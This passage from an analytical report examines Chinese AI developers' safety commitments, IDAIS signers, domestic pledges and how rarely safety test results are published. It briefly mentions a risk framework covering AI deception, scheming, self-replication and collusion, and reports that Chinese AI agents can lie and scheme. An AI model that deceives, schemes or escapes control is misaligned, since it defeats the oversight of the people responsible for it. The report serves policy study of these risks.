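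The signers in London made more detailed demands on developers than any before. They said developers of models with the most advanced hacking abilities should check users' identities and give vetted defenders early access so that they can repair weaknesses. Governments and developers should also agree on thresholds of hacking ability that trigger testing and delayed release. The signers thought delays were especially important for frontier open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them after release. They also asked developers of open models to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, while admitting that this would only slow its spread.

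That passage directly affects most of China's developers, and the Chinese signers didn't hide it at home. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the whole statement in Chinese and English in May 2026, in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Both versions make the same demands on developers. The differences are minor and odd. The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English version, and hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese.

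All five texts ask the state to compel developers in some way, and the London signers wanted the thresholds fixed in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". A scientist who asks for a law to make companies test their models is not predicting that they would do so without one. Read literally, the statements are mild evidence that the signers doubt the companies. A company executive who signs the same text is instead indicating that he would accept the rule, perhaps on condition that it binds his rivals too.

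### Who signed from China

The table covers the first four meetings and includes everyone who works mainly at an institution in mainland China. The employers come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, which gives some people titles they received after signing. For example, it lists Geoffrey Hinton as a Nobel laureate under the Beijing meeting, which took place seven months before he won the prize. "Frontier developer" means one of the nine companies listed earlier.

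| Signer | Employer | Meetings | Frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Peng | Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Beijing | Yes |
| Tang Jie | Zhipu and Tsinghua University | Venice | Yes |
| Li Hang | ByteDance | Beijing | Yes |
| Zhu Yibo | StepFun | Shanghai | Yes |
| Zhang HongJiang | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Oxford, Beijing, Venice | No, state-backed laboratory |
| Huang Tiejun | Beijing Academy; Peking University | Beijing | No, state-backed laboratory |
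| Wang Zhongyuan | Beijing Academy | Beijing, Venice | No, state-backed laboratory |
| Lu Chaochao | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Venice, Shanghai | No, state-backed laboratory |
| Yang Chao | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Venice | No, state-backed laboratory |
| Fu Jie | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai | No, state-backed laboratory |
| Tian Tian | RealAI | Beijing, Shanghai | No, sells safeguards for AI |
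| Tian Suning | China Broadband Capital; AsiaInfo | Beijing | No, investor |
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua University; Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | All four | No |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Tsinghua University | All four | No |
| Xue Lan | Tsinghua University | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | No |
| Fu Ying | None given; leads a Tsinghua centre | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | No |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Oxford, Beijing, Venice | No |
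| Yang Yaodong | Peking University | Beijing, Venice | No |
| He Tianxing | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute; Tsinghua University | Venice, Shanghai | No |
| Xu Wei | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute; Tsinghua University | Shanghai | No |
| Gao Qiqi | Fudan University | Shanghai | No |
| Pan Xudong | Fudan University | Shanghai | No |
| Wei Kai | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Shanghai | No |
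| Hu Naying | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Shanghai | No |
| Brian Tse | Concordia AI | Shanghai | No |

Four of the 25 people worked for a frontier developer. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed in Beijing, and he and Tang Jie make Zhipu the only one of the nine developers represented at two meetings. Nobody from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax signed any of the four texts. For London, Tsinghua's announcement names only the four founders, none of whom is a company employee.

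None of the four signatories from companies signed more than once. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed every time, and Xue, Fu, Zeng and Zhang HongJiang signed three times each. These six people provided 20 of the 44 Chinese signatures, and their repeated signing creates much of the impression of a steady Chinese voice.

Counting the state-backed laboratories raises the number of people whose employers train models to ten out of 25, but those laboratories are a poor guide to what companies will do.

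Wei Kai and Hu Naying may be more useful to watch. Their academy is a research institute under the industry ministry, and both hold posts in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, where Wei chairs the general working group and Hu leads a group on the governance of AI security. Companies deal with such a body when it writes standards or organises pledges. Wei's and Hu's signatures are no better evidence of what a company intends than Yao's is, but the two are better placed to turn text from the Shanghai dialogue into paperwork that companies have to complete.

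Not everyone who attended signed. The organisers named Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent participants in Shanghai, but he is not among the signers, although two of his researchers are. Disapproval seems an unlikely reason, since his laboratory co-hosted the event.

### The foreign signers and the open letters

Frontier developers employed four of the 25 Chinese signers (16%) and two of the 33 people from outside mainland China who signed at least one of the first four texts (about 6%). IDAIS lists one of those two, Sam Bowman, as an employee of Anthropic. The other, Roger Grosse, signed in Oxford as a Toronto professor, but the Center for AI Safety gave Anthropic as his second employer that same year. The count leaves out Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI but runs a non-profit. The Chinese group included a chief executive, a chief scientist and a co-founder,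 while Bowman was a member of technical staff.

Open letters, which people can sign online without attending a meeting, show the opposite result. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, drew one researcher from ByteDance, Hongyi Zhang, and one from SenseTime, a Chinese AI company outside the nine. Roughly 140 employees of Western developers also signed it, including about 30 from OpenAI and 15 from Anthropic, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

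The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in 2025, urges governments to reach an enforceable agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. The call's *Individual Signatories* lists about 45 people who work for Western developers among the lead and initial signers, but only one from a Chinese frontier developer, Tang Jie. The Western signers include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but no head of a leading Western laboratory.

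| Text | Signers based in mainland China | Of these, staff of the nine Chinese developers | Staff of Western developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Venice, 2024 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Statement on AI Risk, 2023 | 9 | 1 | About 140 |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | 9 | 1 | About 45 |

Only one of IDAIS's two lists includes Zhang Ya-Qin for the Venice meeting. The count includes him because he is on that list and convened the meeting.

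The third international statement, the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, can't go into the table. In the Future of Life Institute's wording, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely, and strong public support. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* describes the signers as technologists, academics, religious figures and cultural personalities, which is too broad to count them by employer. It mentions Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft only as people who had acknowledged the danger earlier.

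It is hard to say why the letters drew so few Chinese employees. Both began in the West and spread through networks in which staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind already knew the organisers. Chinese engineers may never have received the link, or may have thought that signing a foreign petition would hurt their careers. Neither reason has much to do with views on AI risk, so the gap of 140 to 1 is a poor measure of how much more Western companies care.

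The Western figure is also a reason to be cautious about what signatures predict. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, and all three companies went on to build far stronger models. That statement made no demands. The Beijing text that Zhang Peng signed would have banned certain products and required his company to register its training runs. He is only one person, but he signed a more demanding text than Altman did.

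Z.ai went further with the Global Call. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA* lists the company itself among the signatory organisations, but no Western frontier developer. This is a mandate in the strict sense, since the company spoke in its own name. Signing still committed it to little, because the call is addressed to governments and its organisers say they do not endorse any specific red line. Their examples include bans on social scoring and mass surveillance, which could be slightly awkward for a Chinese company, although all 193 UNESCO members have accepted that principle.

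The Global Call also provides a rough version of the forecasting test. By the time of the call, employees of three of the nine developers, Z.ai (Zhipu), ByteDance and StepFun, had signed a dialogue statement. Z.ai signed the call in its own name, and the other eight developers did not. One would expect the only company to sign to be among those three if a senior insider's signature predicted the company's behaviour. But this is very weak evidence, because a single company chosen at random from the nine would have been one of those three a third of the time, and ByteDance and StepFun are counterexamples.

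### Whether the dialogues kept companies out

Someone defending the scientists could argue that counting company signers is unfair, because the dialogues are meetings of scientists, were founded by professors, and take no money from the laboratories. A low number of company signers would then reflect only who was invited.

Part of this is right. It explains why the foreign side has only Bowman and Grosse, and it means that Alibaba's and DeepSeek's absence from the IDAIS lists shows very little about either company. Nobody outside knows whether the organisers invited Liang Wenfeng. A refusal would be worth knowing about, but the lists don't show whether he declined or was never invited.

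But four people from companies signed, including a sitting chief executive, and the organisers sought out others. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented the red lines in Beijing to chief executives including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese start-up 01.AI. Lee is not among the signers. At least some Chinese companies have therefore heard the demands from the signers in person, so ignorance can't explain those companies' later conduct.

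The open letters are a better test, because their organisers did not hand-pick the signers. The Center for AI Safety verifies signers by email, and the Global Call lets individuals and organisations apply through an online form and reviews their applications. Any of the nine companies could have applied, but only Z.ai is listed.

Chinese company staff do sign some international texts. GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a global public good* reports that officials from Alibaba signed the Manhattan Declaration, which Bengio co-sponsored. Its ten points call for researchers to cooperate across countries, assess the risks of their models and commit to responsible development. They don't call for any bans. If Alibaba's staff will sign a mild text but are missing from the stricter ones, their employer may care about the difference, though this is a guess from one example.

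Companies also attend public events where the same scientists speak. The largest is the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai every July. The 2025 dialogue ended the day before that year's conference opened, so people could easily attend both. At the 2026 conference, Xue's institute helped to run a forum on AI governance with more than 300 representatives of governments, United Nations agencies, universities, industry and civil society. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) does not list the companies that attended. Even a full list would be weak evidence of their views on safety, since a forum takes only an afternoon and the conference is also a trade fair that most large Chinese technology companies have a commercial reason to attend.

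### Demands that Chinese developers have met or left unmet

No Chinese developer seems to have replied publicly to the dialogues, either to accept a demand or to reject one. Their conduct gives a partial answer:

- **Spend a third of AI research budgets on safety (Oxford and Beijing).** None of the nine has announced that it does, and none seems to have published a figure that would let anyone check.
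- **Register models with the government (Oxford, Beijing and Venice).** Since 2023 Chinese rules have required companies to file public generative AI services with the internet regulator, so developers comply, but the filing is concerned largely with content and does not cover training runs by size.
- **Show the authorities that a system will not cross the red lines (Venice).** No company is known to have volunteered such a demonstration.
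- **Support international red lines (Beijing and Shanghai).** Z.ai did so as a company by joining the Global Call.
- **Check the identity of people who use models with advanced hacking abilities (London).** Chinese online services generally tie accounts to a phone number registered under a real name, but this does nothing about open weights, which anyone can download.
- **Limit what outsiders can do with those hacking abilities (London).** Chinese companies reduced the abilities themselves in some models in October and November 2026, which serves the same purpose by a route the signers had not proposed for cyberattacks.
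- **Delay or restrict the release of dangerous open-weight models (London).** DeepSeek published a release policy with red lines of its own in December 2026.

The last two came within eight months of the London meeting, after about two and a half years in which the earlier statements had little visible effect on the companies. The scientists may not have been the cause. They asked for these things in London because hacking ability was rising quickly, and the companies and their regulators could see that for themselves.

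## Safety commitments that Chinese companies signed themselves

Chinese developers have twice made general, voluntary promises about AI safety in their own names, at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 and in a domestic pledge that December. No law enforces either commitment. Professors have no clear mandate to speak for the companies, but the companies signed these texts themselves, so the texts show how much the companies were prepared to promise of what the scientists had asked for.

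### What the Seoul signatories promised

Sixteen organisations signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese signatory.

Each signatory decides which severe risks its models might pose and at what point each risk would become intolerable. It has to explain how it chose these thresholds and give specific examples. It then assesses its models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. If a model comes too close to a threshold, the company adds safeguards, for instance by changing how the model behaves. The company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold.

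Suppose one of a developer's thresholds is crossed when a model gives a chemistry student real help in making a nerve agent. If testers found such help and the developer couldn't reliably block it, the developer would have to hold the model back. Blocking it is harder for a developer that publishes its weights, since users can remove the safeguards. That may have deterred some Chinese companies from signing, although Meta and Mistral, which also publish weights, did sign.

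The signatories also had to publish all this as a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, so outsiders could check whether they met the deadline. But the companies choose their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. They may also change their approach if they explain why, and may keep commercially sensitive details private.

Other Chinese companies had the chance to sign. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit. He thinks those that did not sign may still have been interested.

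Zhipu doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it signed, so its reasons are partly guesswork. Zhang Peng had signed the Beijing red lines two months earlier, and the company's managers were used to international meetings on AI safety. Zhipu was also the third-largest supplier of language models to Chinese businesses, which may care more about such promises than chat app users do. Signing brought publicity too, as the UK government named Zhipu in a press release and stressed that companies from China had promised to hold back models whose risks they could not control. Alibaba and Tencent had both invested in Zhipu, but neither signed.

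MiniMax and 01.AI signed the commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened (MLex, 2025). Two of the three Chinese signatories were run by people who knew the Beijing red lines at first hand, Kai-Fu Lee at 01.AI and Zhang at Zhipu. That knowledge may have influenced their decisions to sign, but Lee's company took eleven months to do so, and the approaching summit is a simpler explanation for the date.

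### The domestic pledge of December 2024

Seventeen Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), which the China AI Industry Alliance (2024) runs. The industry ministry guides the alliance, and one of the ministry's research institutes, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), drafted the commitments and released them through the alliance, according to CAICT's report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026).

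Seven of the nine frontier developers signed the commitments. ByteDance did so through Volcano Engine, its cloud subsidiary. The other ten signatories included Huawei, Ant, SenseTime, 01.AI and two state-owned telecoms groups. Five more companies had joined by July 2025: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the equipment maker ZTE, and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026, and Moonshot and StepFun were not among them.

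| Developer | Has an employee signed an IDAIS statement? | Seoul commitments | December 2024 pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Yes | Signed, May 2024 | Signed |
| ByteDance | Yes | No | Signed |
| StepFun | Yes | No | No |
| MiniMax | No | Signed, February 2025 | Signed |
| Alibaba | No | No | Signed |
| Tencent | No | No | Signed |
| Baidu | No | No | Signed |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Signed |
| Moonshot | No | No | No |

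An employee's signature on a scientists' statement was a poor predictor of what the company would sign. In the clearest case, StepFun co-founder Zhu Yibo signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025, but the company had signed neither set of commitments by January 2026.

Signing the domestic pledge is also weak evidence of caution. A company that needs the industry ministry's goodwill would find it hard to turn down an invitation from the ministry's institute, CAICT, even if it worried little about extreme risk. The absence of Moonshot and StepFun would be more informative if CAICT were known to have invited them.

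### The two texts compared

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese pledge of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults) | Internal and external teams look for severe and novel threats | Specialists test models before each release or update; for large models the priority is reasoning and performance in fields such as medicine, finance and law |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework; report what models can and can't do; explain what part outsiders play | Disclose safety measures; describe abilities, limits and risks in model documentation or service agreements |
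| Internal organisation | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources | Name a leader responsible for safety and set up specialist teams |
| Risk thresholds | Define when a severe risk becomes intolerable, and give examples | Set "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model that safeguards can't keep below the thresholds | Nothing |
| Model weights | Protect unreleased weights from theft | Take appropriate safety measures when releasing open-source models |
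| Data and infrastructure | Invest in cybersecurity | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt business data, test infrastructure with simulated attacks |
| Research | Give priority to the risks AI poses to society | Study the risks of new applications, including "uncontrollable elements" |

Most importantly, the Chinese text omits the promise to stop. Its "baselines" come closest to a threshold, but each company sets its own, need not publish them, and need not act if a model fails to meet them. A company could find that its model helps people build weapons, release it anyway, and still comply with every clause about testing.

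The Chinese text also gives outsiders a smaller role. It does not include external red-teaming, encourage third parties to report faults, or explain how governments and academics take part, and it sets no deadline for publishing a framework. It omits the Seoul promise to label AI-generated content, though Chinese regulations already cover that. The Chinese companies did promise more on data, infrastructure and open-source releases, and their clause on internal organisation is more specific.

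Singer suggests that red lines are missing because Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI. An earlier crackdown on technology companies had hurt the industry, and red lines could have looked like overregulation. If he is right, the omission is better evidence of the ministry's priorities than of what DeepSeek or Alibaba would have accepted.

### The revision of July 2025, and whether the academics helped to write it

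CAICT presented a revised version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) keeps the first five clauses nearly unchanged and adds a seventh on joining international dialogues and sharing experience of managing risk.

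The sixth clause changed most. In the original, companies promised to assess the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and of robots, including their "uncontrollable elements". In the revision, they promise to assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent this in high-risk scenarios. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that the text doesn't define these risks. At the same session, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so he may have had those in mind. The revision therefore came closer to addressing misuse, one of the scientists' worries, but dropped the only words that came near another, loss of control.

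It is unclear which companies the revision binds. Its preamble attributes the promise to the association's members, none of which is a company. AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round. A reader objected in a comment on the article that the revision set out future work, so companies had not signed it yet, and that DeepSeek had reported on how it carried out the original pledge. CAICT's count of 22 refers to the original text, which fits the reader's account better.

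No available account of the December 2024 pledge names Yao, Xue, Zeng or any other academic among its drafters. Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory helped launch the revision, and Yao attended the session. That shows the academics' institutions were willing to endorse the text, but they may not have helped write it.

The most likely route for the scientists' ideas is CAICT. Two of its staff, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, had signed the Shanghai dialogue's statement just before the launch. CAICT's 2026 report also describes the Venice and Shanghai statements, including the call for red lines, so the drafters' institute knew of them. But the scientists had been asking for red lines since 2023, and neither version of the pledge contains any. If the scientists influenced the revision, they did so on the points that were least burdensome for companies.

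### What "safety" means in the Chinese pledge

Singer sees the domestic pledge as a sign that Chinese and Western developers are converging. He thinks the Seoul text directly inspired it, because the promises are similar and some of the language is identical. He also describes a pattern of China issuing its own version of an idea before joining an international one. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative about two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration. He thinks voluntary pledges like the domestic one may foreshadow regulation, because an earlier pledge from the alliance, in 2019 and 2020, helped shape later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

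Some of CAICT's own writing supports his account of where the ideas came from. In *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk from the same month as the pledge, CAICT wrote that it drew widely on international experience and that understanding of AI risk was converging globally.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, disputes this reading. He argues that *anquan* (safety or security) in the pledge primarily means a Party-led effort that puts political security first. His main evidence is a set of standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. The standards require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values." Ten of the seventeen signatories contributed to these standards. One set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights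 as a possible threat to state power.

Colville also asked three Chinese models for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's gave only a stock reply about the government's work to preserve the culture. Alibaba's recommended some programmes but added praise for official policy.

The wording of the pledge fits neither reading well. In the Seoul text, companies promise red-teaming to identify severe threats. Singer writes that companies in the Chinese text promise the same, but the Chinese clause is mostly about whether a model reasons reliably and performs well in industry, schools and hospitals. He is right that the two texts are similar, but mainly in their procedures, such as having a safety team and testing before release.

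Colville's reading has a similar problem, because the pledge doesn't mention socialist values, political content or national security. Most of its clauses are about data protection, cybersecurity and product reliability, which a cautious software company anywhere might promise. His chatbot tests show that the companies censor their models, as Chinese rules require, but a company could censor its model and also test whether it helps people build weapons. Colville acknowledges that each company has its own internal benchmarks.

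Colville's claim about how the institutions around the pledge used the word "safety" is better supported. CAICT describes the alliance's own safety benchmark, launched in 2024, as a test of content safety, data safety and ethics. In the same passage, its examples of testing for dangerous capabilities all come from abroad. As late as July 2026, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) judged that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treated safety as a compliance obligation. Its contributors, who had visited that year's World AI Conference, found regulators still focused mainly on information security and content.

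The official meaning of AI safety has widened since the companies signed. A revised national governance framework in 2025 gave more space to catastrophic risks and to open-source models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT added frontier risks to its benchmark in February 2026. In May 2026 the internet regulator and two other government bodies listed "operational loss of control" among the risks of AI agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that accepts that people could lose control of very advanced AI but ranks this risk a medium-to-low priority, because it seems unlikely soon.

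A company that signed in December 2024 could have taken *anquan* to mean reliable products, secure servers and acceptable content, so its signature doesn't show that it had considered catastrophic risks.

### What the signatories did afterwards

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each signatory agreed to publish a safety policy. By March 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that had signed had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced AI models. None of the twelve was Chinese. METR's index of these policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI among the signatories that had not published one.

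The non-Chinese companies Mistral and Inflection also missed the deadline. If nationality had made no difference, there was about a one in twenty chance that all three Chinese companies would be among the eight without a framework. MiniMax and 01.AI had signed only a month before the deadline, but Nvidia signed the same day and had published its policy by the deadline. In October 2025 AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. None of the three seems to have published a framework before December 2026.

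That month DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul text, published a release policy with red lines of its own. The list of Seoul signatories was therefore a poor guide to which Chinese developer would publish such a policy.

Companies had an easier task under the domestic pledge. In July 2025, eighteen of them reported how they were carrying it out, and CAICT published 43 practices on a website, covering topics such as safety teams, red-teaming and emergency response. Concordia AI found the entries relatively generic, with little detail about individual companies.

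CAICT, which drafted the pledge, cites Alibaba in its 2026 report as an example of how a company sets a safety baseline. Alibaba's rules cover personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. For an example of how a company decides which frontier risks it will accept, the report cites OpenAI. CAICT had good reason to cite a Chinese developer there, so its choice suggests that it had no published Chinese example to use. Companies may do more in private. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'* (2025) cites a source who said DeepSeek had tested its models for such risks.

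Later pledges have dealt with narrower subjects. In July 2026 the Internet Society of China released one on personal data and AI agents, with Baidu among the companies involved, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). On 4 November 2026 CAICT, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and others launched a convention on AI agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures, including stronger defences against misuse and better internal oversight, but also faster adoption of agents in industry. None of the eight sets a threshold for holding back a model.

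### The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed lab that had signed neither text, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025, around the time of the same Shanghai conference. It was the closest Chinese counterpart to a Seoul-style framework, at least until DeepSeek's policy. They wrote it as a guide for any developer of general-purpose models.

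A developer that followed it would identify severe risks, set thresholds, test its models, reduce the risks it found and assign responsibility for decisions. The thresholds come at two levels. Early warning indicators show that a model is approaching a dangerous ability, and red lines mark the level it must not reach. The areas covered are:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
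- AI research that systems carry out without human control
- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The list has much in common with the red lines that the scientists signed in Beijing in 2024. It shows that Chinese engineers could have written thresholds into a company pledge. Shanghai AI Laboratory helped launch the revised pledge at that conference, so its staff had an obvious opportunity to propose them. It isn't public whether they did, and the companies' pledge ended up with "baselines" instead.

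None of the nine developers is known to have adopted the framework as its own policy. The two organisations could still apply it without the developers' consent because so many Chinese models have open weights. They tested 18 leading Chinese and foreign models against its indicators and red lines, and published the results in a technical report.

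## Published safety tests of Chinese models

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI tested leading models against their framework. No model crossed a red line, and none reached the early warning level for cyberattacks. Those results are little evidence of how Alibaba or DeepSeek behaves, because the testers did not need either company's cooperation. A developer's own results are better evidence, because the company has to pay for the tests and decide to show outsiders what it found, including anything embarrassing. In October 2026 the American research firm SemiAnalysis counted how often Chinese developers had done this.

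### How SemiAnalysis counted

SemiAnalysis collected 857 models that the nine frontier developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a safety result published for the specific model in 31 cases (3.6%), according to *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Only nine models (1.1%) had a result public by the day of launch.

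*فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (Arab48, 2026) reports that the researchers gathered 741 models meant for products and 116 research models, and recorded when each appeared, under what licence, and whether its weights were available. They then searched model cards (the documents in which developers describe a model), launch notes and technical reports. They counted a document only if it gave a figure or a substantive finding about the named model's harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities.

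General claims that a company had trained or evaluated a model for safety did not count. For example, DeepSeek states in its public document about its models and training that it runs safety evaluations, attacks its own models to find faults and develops internal systems for managing risk. These claims may be true, but they give a reader nothing to check about any particular model.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
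|---|---|---|
| Result for the specific model, public at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result for the specific model, public only later | 22 | 2.6% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| In none of these groups | 13 | 1.5% |

The 13 in the last row comes from subtraction, and Reuters does not explain it. These may be releases whose documents discuss safety in some detail but give no result that a reader can tie to that exact model. Counting all 13 as disclosures would only raise the share from 3.6% to 5.1%.

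The 22 late results matter more, especially for models with open weights. If a test result appears a month after a company releases a model's weights, it can still warn users, but the company can no longer withhold the model.

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. These tests measure whether a model could help with serious harm or escape control, so they come closest to testing for what the scientists fear. This finding is harder to explain away than the 3.6%, because it concerns only the strongest models and a company could have disproved it with a single well-documented release.

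### How far to trust the 3.6%

The percentage depends heavily on what counts as a release. Developers often publish a model in several sizes, and SemiAnalysis did not count results for the main model as covering its other sizes and versions. If a company tested only the largest of eight sizes and published the results, the count would show one release with published results and seven without, even if the seven smaller models were much less capable.

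Nobody has published the count by family, so only a rough calculation is possible. If every release belonged to a family of five, and each of the 31 results covered its whole family, the results would cover 155 releases, or 18%, which is five times the published share. More than four fifths of the releases would still have no result.

SemiAnalysis warned against using individual companies' shares to rank them on safety, because the companies label versions and sizes differently. A company that publishes many small variants would look worse than one that publishes a single model with the same test report.

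Reuters reports only totals for the whole period, so its figures can't show whether disclosure rose after the scientists began signing statements or after the companies signed their domestic pledge in December 2024. When the period began, more than two years before the first dialogue in Oxford, few people expected a language model's documentation to include safety results.

There is no matching figure for American developers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published safety reports or model cards for some major launches, but a count of every small American release might also produce a low percentage, so it would be wrong to compare China's 3.6% with an assumed American figure near 100%. For the strongest models, American developers do seem to publish more about safety than Chinese developers. *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times,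 also found fewer public disclosures in China than in the United States.

### Tests that stay private

SemiAnalysis looked for published results, so the 813 releases without any may include models that their developers tested thoroughly. Some private testing certainly happens, because the state requires it. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must submit a safety assessment report of more than 100 pages covering training data and security measures, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. They also have to show that the model answers sensitive questions acceptably, which can take tens of thousands of test questions.

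Companies have made more than 6,000 of these filings, including 67 by Alibaba and three by DeepSeek. They cover products and algorithms, so they don't correspond one to one with model releases. DeepSeek, for example, has released far more than three models.

In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie researcher on Chinese AI policy, says company employees spend the overwhelming majority of their time on the tests regulators require checking political and social content. In 2023, he says, companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote their rules and worked through the first approvals. The process has since become more like registration, though companies still have to run and submit a battery of tests.

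The companies therefore have staff who can test a model at scale and write up the results for a sceptical censor. But a model can pass the censor's review by avoiding forbidden subjects and still be very useful to someone planning a cyberattack. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. They do not require developers to assess risks that grow with a model's abilities, and neither does the governance framework that TC260, the standards body, published in September 2026.

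There is less evidence of private tests for more extreme risks. The South China Morning Post's source said that DeepSeek had run such tests. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a less than one in five chance that the company internally runs dangerous-capability tests of the highest standard. That is one person's guess, and DeepSeek could be taking the risk seriously even if it runs weaker tests.

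El Balad (2026), in *وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي الصينيون يتعلمون الخداع والتحايل على القيود*, an Arabic summary of a Reuters investigation, reports that several Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi, have begun to set up in-house safety evaluation teams. If those teams do serious work, the companies may publish more results, or they may keep them internal.

CAICT also tests Chinese models, and in July 2025 it released safety evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two DeepSeek models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT's tests found high risks in Chinese models and that most of the reported results were anonymised. Anonymity probably helps persuade companies to take part, but it keeps buyers from learning which models to avoid. However, Concordia AI notes that CAICT published its full results for coding models for the first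 time in its 2025 report on AI safety.

A careful company might have several reasons not to publish safety test results. Domestic customers may not ask for them, and a high score on a hacking test could attract attackers as well as buyers. Tests also use computing power, which is scarce in China. Asia Society says that limited access to advanced chips constrains safety evaluation as well as training. None of these reasons would stop a company from publishing tests it had already run in fields where its model did badly and so posed little danger.

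### DeepSeek's evaluation in *Nature*

The most prominent safety evaluation by a Chinese developer appeared in September 2025, when *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek had released the model and its weights in January, with a technical paper that contained little about safety. During peer review, the company added a description of its safety tests and compared the results with those of rival models.

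The tests mostly measured how the model responded to harmful requests. DeepSeek judged R1 on its own to be moderately safe, at about the level of an OpenAI model from May 2024. It rated its service more highly because the service adds what the company calls a risk control system, which screens conversations and blocks dangerous ones. People who download the weights get the model without that system, so the higher rating applied to them only if they built something similar.

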